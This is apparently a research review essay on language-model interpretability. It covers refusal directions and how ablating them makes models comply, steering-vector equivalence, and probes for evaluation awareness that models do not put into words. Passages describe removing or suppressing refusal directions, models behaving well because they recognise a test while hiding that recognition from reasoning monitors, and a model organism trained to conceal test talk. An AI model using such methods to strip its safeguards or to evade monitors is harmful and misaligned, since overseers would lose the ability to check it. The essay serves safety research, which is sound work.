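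The number of refusals that stop also depends on which safety direction researchers remove. In another test on Gemma, Joad and colleagues removed each of the 11 directions in turn, and no single removal stopped more than 14% of refusals. Adding any of the same directions made the model refuse nearly everything. A direction can therefore be enough to cause refusals even though the model hardly depends on it. In each model, they also found a single direction whose removal stopped about 70% of refusals or more, so many refusals do seem to rely on a common component.

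### A shared core of features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for this component. For each kind of refusal, they ranked features by how much more often they were active just before a refusal than just before a helpful answer. They then compared the top 1,000 of Gemma's 16,384 features across the 11 kinds. At each of the three layers they examined, between 878 and 893 features were on all 11 lists. They call these features a shared core. The rest form a "tail" associated with particular styles, such as curt replies of "I don't understand" or repeated legal disclaimers. On this account, the refusal directions differ but have similar effects because each is a different mixture of mostly the same features.

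The core is probably smaller than estimated. Few features are active at any one token, so lists of 1,000 may include many that barely distinguish refusals from answers, and those could appear on every list for reasons unrelated to refusal. Steering with only the top ten features for each kind provides better evidence. It also increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, while steering with random features had much weaker effects.

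It is also unclear what the shared features represent. Joad and colleagues had GPT-4 label features based on the requests that activated them most. GPT-4 labeled one feature "Malware and doxxing requests" when the examples were about crime, but "Translate/Transcribe Attached Media" when they were about unsupported tasks. The feature could represent something common to both, such as a request the model won't carry out, or it could be a mixture of unrelated things.

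### What a yes-or-no score hides

The last column of the table shows that the directions produce different kinds of refusal, which WildGuard's scores don't capture because they only record whether a response is a refusal. When Joad and colleagues asked Gemma how to steal money from an old lady, the "humanizing" direction made it answer that it was an AI and not capable of stealing. The direction for incomplete requests made it say it couldn't understand the question, and the one for inappropriate topics made it condemn the theft as "morally reprehensible".

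A language model sorted the steered answers by the reason they gave for refusing: inability, safety or ethics, an unclear request, or no particular reason. A fifth category held answers that didn't refuse. In Gemma, the reason usually matched the kind of request used to derive the direction, but the match was weaker in the other models. Under the "humanizing" direction, safety or ethics was the most common reason in both Llama (48%) and Qwen (64%). Under the direction for incomplete requests, 60% of Qwen's answers weren't refusals.

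The directions might reflect the topics of the requests instead of the reasons for refusing. Joad and colleagues tested this by rewriting the requests used to derive a direction, keeping the topic but inviting a different kind of refusal. When they rewrote safety requests as requests beyond the model's abilities, the new direction raised the number of refusals citing inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. The other five attempts changed little. Three rewrites toward safety requests raised the number of refusals citing safety from 26 to between 30 and 33, and the other two had no effect. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing, but one large change in six attempts is modest support for that.

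Even the yes-or-no score depends on what counts as refusing. On answers where three annotators agreed, WildGuard's labels matched theirs 96.3% of the time, compared with 90.0% for matching stock phrases. But the annotators disagreed on about 11% of all answers. For example, one user asked where to take a friend for dinner, and the model asked what food the friend liked. WildGuard classified this reply as a refusal, though most people would consider it a sensible question.

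Whether these differences matter depends on what the score is for. A company that wants to know how often harmful requests get through may not care why the model declines. The reason does matter to a user, because a reply that the request is unclear invites them to try again and a safety refusal doesn't. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), which studies how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, points out that refusal research typically measures whether models comply, not how good their responses are. A model that stops refusing such a person may still respond badly.

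### Cones and independent directions

A single kind of refusal may also involve several directions. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for them by optimisation instead of averaging. They started from a random direction and adjusted it until adding it caused refusals and removing it prevented them, with little effect on answers to harmless requests. They then extended the search to a cone, the set of all directions of the form

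r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least zero

where the vectors b₁ to bₙ are at right angles to one another. With two vectors, for example, the cone is the quarter-plane between them. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which sampled directions affected refusal. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension increased, especially in smaller models.

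The vectors that span a cone are at right angles, but that doesn't make them separate mechanisms. If r and v are at right angles, ablating v leaves the projection onto r unchanged at that layer:

r·(h − (h·v)v) = r·h − (h·v)(r·v) = r·h

Later layers, however, compute their additions from the altered activation. Suppose the activation is (3, 1), v is the first axis and r the second, and the next layer adds the first number to the second. Normally the result is (3, 4), so the projection onto r is 4. If we ablate v first, the activation becomes (0, 1) and the next layer adds nothing, so the projection onto r is 1. Wollschläger and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 2B, ablating either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.

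They therefore propose a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions are independent if ablating either one leaves the cosine between the activation and the other direction unchanged at every layer they examine. By adding this requirement to the optimisation, they found several directions nearly independent of the difference-of-means direction and of one another. Ablating each one prevented refusals more often than ablating a random direction did, though the directions found later had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together prevented more refusals than ablating one, and ablating four or more prevented more than ablating the difference-of-means direction.

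Independent refusal directions are a problem for anyone who identifies refusal with the difference-of-means direction, because removing one could make the model comply without lowering the reading along the difference-of-means direction. A defender can answer that this happens only under an artificial intervention. Wollschläger and colleagues partly address that objection. They show that specially optimised inputs can also suppress one of the independent directions and that the model then often complies, though those inputs aren't ordinary requests either.

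Finding several directions doesn't show that there are several mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues trained all the directions to produce the same target answers, which they had generated using the difference-of-means direction, and they acknowledge that this may have limited the search. Some variety is also to be expected, because adding a component that later layers ignore to an effective vector produces a different vector that is also effective. The independence test covers only the cosines with the chosen directions at the last token of the prompt, so two directions could pass it and still act on the same later part of the network.

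### Recognising harm and refusing

That later part may respond partly to the model's own assessment of the request. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated this assessment from the decision to refuse. They noticed that models often stopped refusing when the formatting tokens that normally follow a user's message were missing, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

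At the end of the instruction, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, and at the end of the prompt, by whether the model would refuse it. The evidence came from cases where the model made a mistake. Harmful requests that it accepted lay closer to other harmful requests at the earlier token and to other accepted requests at the later one. Harmless requests that it refused lay closer to other harmless requests at the earlier token and to other refused requests at the later one. The difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests at the earlier token gives a harmfulness direction, and in Llama 2 its cosine with the refusal direction was only about 0.1.

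Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone couldn't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues then asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Models normally answered "No" for a request to make a cake. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

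The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of harm. The second is ambiguous, because "No" is both the correct answer about a cake and a typical word of refusal. When Zhao and colleagues steered along the refusal direction on a request to make a bomb, the answer changed from "Certainly" to "No". The model presumably still classified bombs as harmful, so the direction may just promote negative words. A reader of their post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the effect might be shallow, and suggested that, for a language model, refusing might just mean producing refusal words.

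Other work supports the separation but suggests that a harm reading may not measure harm alone. *HARC* (2026) reports that the similarity between the two directions varies by layer, and that the same structure appears in five model families. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) cites a finding by Karne (2026) that internal monitors and separate safety classifiers flag refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. Karne's explanation is that explicit wording makes both flagging and refusal more likely. A harm reading could therefore partly measure how openly a request mentions the harm.

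### One property, several, or one switch

Someone who thinks refusal is one property with variants can point to the large common component that Son and colleagues found, and to the finding that adding almost any refusal direction makes a model refuse. On this view, the reason a model gives is a detail of how it refuses. Someone who thinks "refusal" names several properties can point to the requests that Gemma still declined without its safety direction. They can add that developers need the distinction, because they may want to reduce excessive safety refusals without making the model invent answers to questions it can't answer.

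The third interpretation is that several inputs feed one final switch. Suppose that a model refuses when

s = harm + ignorance + unclearness

exceeds some threshold. Raising any of the three can cause a refusal, so very different directions have the same effect when added. Removing the harm signal stops safety refusals but leaves the others, and removing several inputs together has a bigger effect than removing one. This would explain much of what Joad and colleagues and Wollschläger and colleagues observed. It also fits the evidence from Zhao and colleagues that models represent harm before they represent the decision to refuse. But the difference-of-means direction can't be the whole switch if removing an independent direction stops refusals without changing it.

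An interchange intervention, which copies an internal value from one run of a model into another, could test whether different kinds of refusal share a state. Researchers would locate a candidate state using only safety refusals, then copy its value from a request the model answered into a run where it is about to say that it doesn't know. If the model then tries to answer, the two kinds of refusal share that state. If the same operation stops only safety refusals, refusal is better described as several properties. Copying values from real requests would be important because adding a large vector could activate a pathway that is normally dormant.

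If there is a common state, researchers could test what the harm signal does by removing it before it reaches that state. If the signal switches refusal on, the model should stop refusing harmful requests but still decline unclear ones. If it only determines the kind of refusal, the model should still refuse harmful requests but give a different reason. Zhao and colleagues' steering results favour the switch interpretation for safety refusals, because raising the harm signal was enough to make models refuse. There is less evidence about what causes other refusals.

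The answer may also differ for models that reason in writing before they respond. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that in such models, the written reasoning and the activations each carry a signal to refuse, and that the reasoning partly resists steering. A search for what controls refusal in those models would have to include the written reasoning as well as the activations.

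## Whether steering singles out one direction

Adding any of several quite different directions makes a model refuse, and Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions with this effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that refusal isn't unusual in this respect. On their account, infinitely many vectors have the same effect on a model's output as any given steering vector, so successful steering can't show which vector represents a trait.

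### Different vectors with the same effect

If someone changes an activation slightly, the model's outputs (its next-token scores) change roughly in proportion, and a table of numbers called the Jacobian, J, gives the proportions. J has a row for each output and a column for each number in the activation. Steering along v with strength α changes the outputs by about

α·Jv

Now suppose that Jn = 0 for some vector n, so that moving the activation slightly along n has no effect on the outputs. Then

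J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

and v + n steers the model just as v does, as long as α is small. So does v + βn for any number β, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors. The vectors with Jn = 0 make up the null space of J.

For example, take a model with three numbers in its activation and two outputs:

J = [[1, 0, 2], [0, 1, 1]]

The first output is h₁ + 2h₃ and the second is h₂ + h₃. Steering along v = (1, 0, 0) raises the first output by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. The vector n = (−2, −1, 1) changes the first output by −2 + 2 = 0 and the second by −1 + 1 = 0, so it is in the null space. Their sum, v + n = (−1, −1, 1), changes the outputs by −1 + 2 = 1 and −1 + 1 = 0. This is the same effect as v, but the cosine between v and v + n is −1/√3, or about −0.58, so they point in partly opposite directions.

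The two vectors give different results when used as readouts. For the activation h = (3, 1, 0), the projection onto v is 3, while the dot product with v + n is −3 − 1 + 0 = −4. With a threshold of zero, the property is present according to the first readout and absent according to the second, and steering cannot determine which is right.

Neither vector is a reliable readout of the first output, either. The activations (3, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) differ by n, so both produce the outputs 3 and 1, but the reading along v is 3 for the first activation and 1 for the second. A readout that is unaffected by adding n has to be at right angles to n. The first row of J, (1, 0, 2), is at right angles to n and reads the first output exactly, yet its cosine with v is only 0.45. A vector that produces an effect can therefore differ from the best readout of that effect even in a fully linear model, which may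 be one reason Galeone and colleagues found detecting directions that failed to control.

A defender of the direction view can reasonably reply that steering does single out a direction. Every vector v + βn is the sum of (⅓, −⅓, ⅓), which is perpendicular to n, and some multiple of n, which has no effect. That shared first part could be the trait's direction. But a difference-of-means vector would then be the right direction only after someone had removed its null part, which requires knowing the null space.

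### Two experiments on five traits

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each trait, they wrote 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, such as requests to describe the quarter's results in a professional email and in a text to a friend. They computed v as the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of prompts at the middle layer.

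The first experiment compared steering along v with steering along the sum of v and a random vector of length 1 at right angles to it, using 100 new prompts. Automatic classifiers scored the answers for the trait. The difference was measured with Cohen's d, the gap between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation, and values below 0.2 were treated as negligible. Averaged over ten random vectors, d was between 0.06 and 0.19 for every trait and model. With 50 random vectors, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.29 and exceeded 0.2 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama.

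In the second experiment, they compared v with a vector from a different recipe, the first principal component of the activations.

| Trait | Llama: cosine | Llama: d | Qwen: cosine | Qwen: d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | −0.33 | −0.07 | 0.24 | −0.02 |
| Formality | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Politeness | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment | −0.54 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Truthfulness | 0.08 | −0.11 | −0.32 | −0.10 |

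The cosines range from −0.54 to 0.32, but the effects of any two vectors differ by less than 0.27. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that very different vectors are interchangeable.

### What the similar scores show

The first experiment can't distinguish between formality depending on one direction and depending on many, because v plus a random vector still contains all of v. If formality depended on exactly one direction, a random vector would be almost at right angles to it, so adding one would barely change the scores.

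The added vectors may also have been too small to matter. They had length 1, whereas v is a raw difference between averages. Venkatesh and Kurapath don't report the length of v, but if it were 10, adding a unit vector at right angles would turn v by less than 6 degrees.

In a separate test, Venkatesh and Kurapath made the added vectors as long as v and measured how far the next-token scores moved. The additions moved the scores 54% to 105% as far as v had, whereas a null vector would not have moved them. They emphasise that adding such a vector to v changed the scores less than replacing v with a random vector did. A smaller change is expected, because replacing v removes its effect as well as adding a new one. If those two effects are equally large and unrelated, the ratio of the first change to the second should be 1/√2, or about 0.71, by Pythagoras' theorem. The ratios in Qwen were 0.67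 to 0.73, so the additions there had about as much effect as any other vector of that length.

The second experiment is a better test because the second vector need not contain v, but two vectors would also have the same effect if neither did anything. Venkatesh and Kurapath say that their vectors reliably shift behaviour, and they plot trait scores at steering strengths from 0 to 3, but they give no effect size for v compared with no steering. That comparison matters for the sentiment result in Llama, because if steering along v clearly made answers more positive, one would expect a vector that points partly the other way to have a different effect. A principal component also has no natural sign, so whoever computes it has to choose which end counts as positive.

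A small d isn't enough to establish equivalence either. With 100 independent answers per condition, chance alone would produce an average absolute d of about 0.11 between two identical vectors. The averages in the first experiment, about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, are close to this, which supports the argument. But the 95% margin of error for any one vector is about ±0.28, wider than the limit of 0.2. The limit should also depend on the size of v's effect. A difference of 0.2 is minor if v shifts the trait by 3 standard deviations, but it is two-thirds of the effect if v shifts it by only 0.3.

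In a further test with several kinds of prompt, Cohen's d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisier classifiers, but d is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation, so extra noise should lower d for the same difference.

### Whether prompts share a null space

In the three-number example, J had to have a null space because there were fewer outputs than activation numbers. Language models have more outputs than activation numbers. Llama, for example, has 4,096 activation numbers at each layer and many more possible tokens, so its J could in principle have no null space.

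Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that most of the space is null in practice, but they estimated this from the activations rather than from J. Across 200 prompts, they found that activations in Llama varied noticeably along 57 to 63 dimensions. If they used one activation per prompt, the count couldn't have exceeded 200 in any model. The count also doesn't establish that the remaining directions are null, because activations can fail to vary along a direction that has a strong effect, as with the value h₂ in the toy network of Makelov and colleagues. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified that the space where activations don't vary coincides with the null space of J.

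The conclusion that many steering vectors are equivalent is much safer if the only evidence is a trait score. For a single score, J has only one row, so on any one prompt, 4,095 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions have no first-order effect on the score. This is true whatever the rank of the full J.

But J changes with the prompt, because the effect of an activation depends on what the later layers do with it. Suppose that on a second prompt the three-number model's second output is just h₂. Steering along v still changes the outputs by (1, 0), but steering along v + n now changes them by (1, −1), so the two vectors are no longer equivalent. In this example, only the zero vector is null on both prompts. For v and v + n to be equivalent on every prompt, n has to be in the null space of every prompt's J.

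Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that such a shared null space exists because the model's weights are the same for every prompt. Other work gives some reason to doubt this. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) reports that a version of J computed for a single input has very few important dimensions, and that many of them relate to the most likely next token. This suggests that each prompt has a large approximate null space, but the most likely token changes from prompt to prompt, so the null space probably does too. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic researchers averaged Jacobians over 1,000 prompts, because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to mention a concept with the way it is using the concept at that moment. They note that the resulting vectors, one per token, may span the whole residual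 stream, in which case no direction is null for the average Jacobian.

The whole argument also assumes that effects grow in proportion to steering strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also trained two vectors that steer towards different tasks but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task. Two vectors that are equivalent at low strength could therefore have different effects at the strengths researchers use. However, these results don't support the direction view, because the direction of the first vector alone doesn't determine its effect. Hewitt optimised the vectors to behave this way, and he accepts that models may process some other directions linearly.

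### Sufficient, necessary or used

Even if only one vector could produce a behaviour, the model might not normally rely on it. A steering experiment tests whether a direction is sufficient, meaning that adding it produces the behaviour. Two other properties need their own tests:

- The direction is necessary if the behaviour stops when someone removes it.
- The model uses the direction if the differences along it that arise on ordinary inputs affect what the model does.

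*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) studied the choice of output language in seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters. To find an axis between English and Chinese, Srivastav ran translated sentence pairs through each model, computed 150 principal components at every layer, and kept the one that best separated the two languages. In Qwen 3.5-2B, which wrote almost no Chinese in this setting without steering, adding five times the average gap between the languages at layer 18 produced answers with 99.4% Chinese characters. A random vector of the same length produced 2.7%. This comparison shows that steering along the direction is sufficient to change the output language, and that the effect doesn't come just from disturbing the model.

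Removing the axis had a much weaker effect. When the model was writing Chinese, 89.0% of its characters were Chinese. Ablating the axis at an early or middle layer hardly changed this share, but ablating it at the last layer reduced it to 17.6%. Srivastav describes the axis as one useful part of a broader representation and interprets the drop as a fallback to English, not as proof that the axis is necessary. The method supports this caution because it set the projection to the average over sentences in both languages, a point between the two rather than the absence of any language. After an early ablation, later layers could also have recovered the language from other tokens. Ablating the axis at every layer at once would test this.

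The study also compares two ways of building a steering vector, and its comparison is better than Venkatesh and Kurapath's because steering clearly changed the outcome. With the vectors matched in size, the principal component made Qwen write Chinese in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.2% for a vector built from contrasting activations. When steering the other way, the rates were 47.5% and 25.2%. Both vectors worked to some extent, so more than one direction is effective, but the principal component was more effective.

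Two steering interventions can also score nearly the same on the behavior they target but differ greatly in their other effects. On 200 science questions, moderate steering made the model reason in Chinese in 98% of its answers, and strong steering did so in 100%. The model answered 80.5% of the questions correctly with moderate steering and none with strong steering.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found the opposite, a variable they could read but not use to steer. People's willingness to take risks depends on whether an earlier loss is settled or only on paper, like a fall in the price of shares they haven't sold. Walsh and Barkett looked for this distinction in Gemma 3 4B. They computed a difference of means at layer 18 from 756 matched pairs of prompts, one about a settled outcome and one about an open one. The settled prompt had the higher projection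 onto this difference in 91.1% of 756 new pairs, and in 80.6% of 324 pairs that asked the model to make a choice.

They then steered the model on those 648 choice prompts, where it chose a wager of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. The median change in both was zero at all five strengths, from −50 to +150. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs whichever way they steered. The model's unsteered choices didn't follow the readout either. Within pairs, the difference in projection correlated at only 0.07 with the difference in wagers and 0.00 with the difference in risk levels.

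This is good evidence that the vector doesn't control these choices at that layer, but weaker evidence that the model ignores whether an outcome is settled. When Walsh and Barkett asked the model to classify the scenarios directly, steering at +100 raised the share classified as settled from 14.0% to only 19.8%, though this check was rough because some prompts contained the instruction twice. If the vector barely changes the model's explicit classifications, it may not be how the model stores the distinction. They also steered only at the final token, so later layers could still read the original information from earlier tokens. Copying the value from a settled prompt into an open one at every token would be a fairer test of whether the model uses it.

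### Rules that could pick one vector

When the evidence fits many vectors, a researcher can add a rule that selects one of them. In the three-number example, the equivalent vectors are all those of the form (1 − 2β, −β, β). The shortest is (⅓, −⅓, ⅓), and the sparsest (the one with the fewest non-zero numbers) is (1, 0, 0). Each rule selects a single vector, but the two vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.58. Since they steer identically, a researcher can't use steering experiments on that prompt to tell which rule is right.

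Testing on more prompts helps even without such a rule, because a direction that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. To check whether any null space remains, researchers could compute J for many prompts and look for directions that have no effect on any of them. They shouldn't average the Jacobians first, because a direction that raises an output on one prompt and lowers it on another could then appear null. For the same reason, two steering vectors should match on each prompt, not just in their average trait score.

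A researcher can also count later activations as evidence. Adding n at layer 16 leaves it in the residual stream at layer 17 unless that layer cancels it. This makes v and v + n easy to tell apart but doesn't show which one is the trait. A stricter rule would require the trait's vector to work at several layers. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, provide some support for comparing layers this way. They found that what a neuron adds to the residual stream keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. But Srivastav found that the layers where steering works differ between models, language pairs and even the two directions of one pair, so this requirement might exclude every vector.

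**Sparsity.** Sparse autoencoders apply a rule of this kind, because they represent each activation with only a few features. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether these features correspond to known concepts. They generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained several kinds of autoencoder on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A classifier generally needed about ten features before its accuracy stopped improving.

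Mueller and colleagues then steered with the single feature that correlated best with each concept. They divided its effect on that concept by the sum of its effects on the others, as measured by probes at the last layer. The average ratio ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across the autoencoders and models, so the unintended effects together exceeded the intended one. One of the autoencoders learns from differences between pairs of sentences, and its features are provably identifiable under certain assumptions. It was among the best at detecting concepts, but its average ratios were only 0.29 to 0.50. Proving that a method recovers the right features therefore doesn't guarantee that each feature controls only one thing.

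However, the effect of steering with two of the features at once was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the strange combinations that Hewitt constructed may be uncommon among features that nobody optimised to produce them. But the sentences came from an artificial grammar with only four concepts, so features for traits like "evil" could behave differently. Sparse decompositions also depend on how many vectors are allowed. The Anthropic researchers who averaged Jacobians had more vectors than dimensions, so they could decompose each activation in many ways. They limited how many vectors a decomposition could use, and they call the limit somewhat arbitrary.

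The neurons in a feed-forward block are natural units of the network, because each one applies a non-linear function to its own value, and mixing their values would change the result. Each active neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, much like a built-in steering vector. The individual numbers in the residual stream have no such special status. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out in an appendix that multiplying the activations by an invertible matrix, and the next layer's weights by its inverse, leaves what the layer computes unchanged.

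Researchers long avoided neurons because a single neuron often responds to unrelated inputs, but recent results are more favourable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control behaviour on a grammar task. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are sparse, and that people can describe them concisely and predict their activity. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

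A neuron with a clear effect can still be an ambiguous readout. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel, so its activity doesn't show which John the text is about.

The vector for a whole trait doesn't identify a unique combination of neurons, either. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and a trait like "evil" probably involves at least as many. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons that write to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so different combinations of neurons can add the same vector. Steering along that vector can't show which combination the model uses. To find out, researchers would have to record which neurons are active when the model shows the trait without steering, and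 then switch those neurons off.

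## Whether a readout can be trusted when behaviour shows nothing

A readout would be most useful when a model recognises a test, behaves well for that reason and never mentions the test. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, warns that such a model could look harmless in evaluations and act differently in real use. But a readout is also hardest to check in this case, because the model does nothing that would confirm it.

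Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by having a second model search the reasoning that a model writes before its answer for remarks such as "this looks like a test". The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found a reason to distrust this measure when it compared two Anthropic models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 identified them 45.5% of the time. But the rate at which they mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures from Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6.

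The difference between 45.5% and 2.3% shows that fewer remarks about tests need not mean less awareness of them, but it doesn't measure how often Opus 4.6 silently recognised a test. The question invites the model to look for signs of a test, so it may notice something it had missed while working. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use separately from its propensity to do so. A direct question measures the ability.

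In newer models, written reasoning is becoming less informative in other ways. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Researchers can't learn much about a particular run from a remark that appears in nearly all of them. The same news report says that, without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models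 are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. UK AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models leave things out on their own.

Anthropic already uses internal readouts to look for test awareness that behaviour doesn't show. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 means that the readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Checking these figures would require knowing in which transcripts the model really recognised the test.

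### A model trained to signal without words

Donnelly and colleagues tried to supply that knowledge by training a model to reveal its recognition through a meaningless symbol. They started with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, and trained it in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned it on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional company, Guild AI. According to the documents, the company's X100 models add a marker, the section sign (§), to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated.
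2. They collected the model's answers to benchmark questions and to real user requests from a dataset called WildChat. They kept only the benchmark answers with the marker and the WildChat answers without it.
3. Another language model edited the reasoning to remove talk of tests and of the marker. Donnelly and colleagues then trained their model to prefer the edited versions.

A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to have some property so that they can study it. In most tests of this one, a system prompt told it that it was an X100 model. A judge found remarks about test-like questions in 3.4% of its reasoning passages, compared with 10.1% for the original Qwen. Remarks that the user meant to test the model fell from 8.8% to 0.3%. Of the 714 marked answers the judge examined, only 93 came with reasoning in which the model described the question as test-like. The marker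 therefore labels individual answers, and in most cases the reasoning doesn't show that the model recognised the question as test-like.

### Probes, a lens and an oracle

Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether three kinds of readout could predict the marker from activations that the model computed before writing it. They built all the readouts on the original Qwen, so none could learn what the marker meant.

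Four of the ten linear probes are differences in mean activations between contrasting prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The largest set has 16 such pairs. The other six probes come from the original model's reasoning. They compare activations just before a sentence that mentions a test with activations just before other sentences.

**The Jacobian Lens.** This is the method for which Anthropic researchers averaged Jacobians over many prompts. It converts an activation h into probabilities for words:

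lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here J is the average Jacobian from that layer to the last one, norm is a rescaling step, W converts a final activation into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result estimates which words the activation makes the model more likely to say. Donnelly and colleagues added up the probabilities of words such as "benchmark" and "graded", and in some versions compared the total with the total for words such as "customer" and "everyday". Different word lists and comparisons gave 22 readouts.

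An **activation oracle** is a copy of the original model, fine-tuned to answer questions about an activation that researchers insert into its first layer. The question here was "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" The readout is how strongly the oracle favours "evaluation" over "deployment" as its answer.

The table gives AUROC scores (0.5 is chance) at the last token before the model starts to reason, where Donnelly and colleagues found the strongest results. BBH is a set of reasoning problems. EvalAwareBench and Triggers consist of harmful requests that may contain hints that the model is being tested.

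| Test set | 16-pair direction | Best probe | Best lens readout | Best oracle readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.477 | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.931 | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.485 | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable. The BBH scores are less impressive than they look, because every BBH prompt begins with "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the marker with an AUROC of 0.973. On Triggers, no method did clearly better than guessing. The best probe and the best lens readout found a real signal in WildChat, but on EvalAwareBench the probe's signal disappeared and the lens readout's weakened.

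The medians also somewhat overstate performance. The lens result is for the best of 22 versions and the oracle result is for the best of 18, which the researchers chose using the same four test sets. Anthropic's published lens readout reached a median of only 0.531. With the oracle's fine-tuning switched off, the best of the 18 versions still reached 0.580, so the fine-tuning added little. Donnelly and colleagues also ran the probe procedure with 12 neutral directions, whose 95th-percentile score was 0.692, above the best probe's 0.661.

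### What the marker measures

These scores count against the readouts only if the marker is a good label. One worry is that it tracks exam-like questions instead of a belief about being tested. Donnelly and colleagues varied the system prompt, and the share of answers with the marker changed as follows:

| Test set | "You are an X100 model" only | Plus "being evaluated" | Plus "deployed for a customer" | Plus "not being evaluated" |
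|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real requests) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 7.6% | 0.2% |
| Agentic Misalignment (simulated office work) | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The MMLU questions are the same in every column, but the marker almost disappears in the last one, where the system prompt states that this is not an evaluation. The format of the questions alone therefore doesn't trigger the marker. Donnelly and colleagues reasonably infer that the model connects the marker with evaluation.

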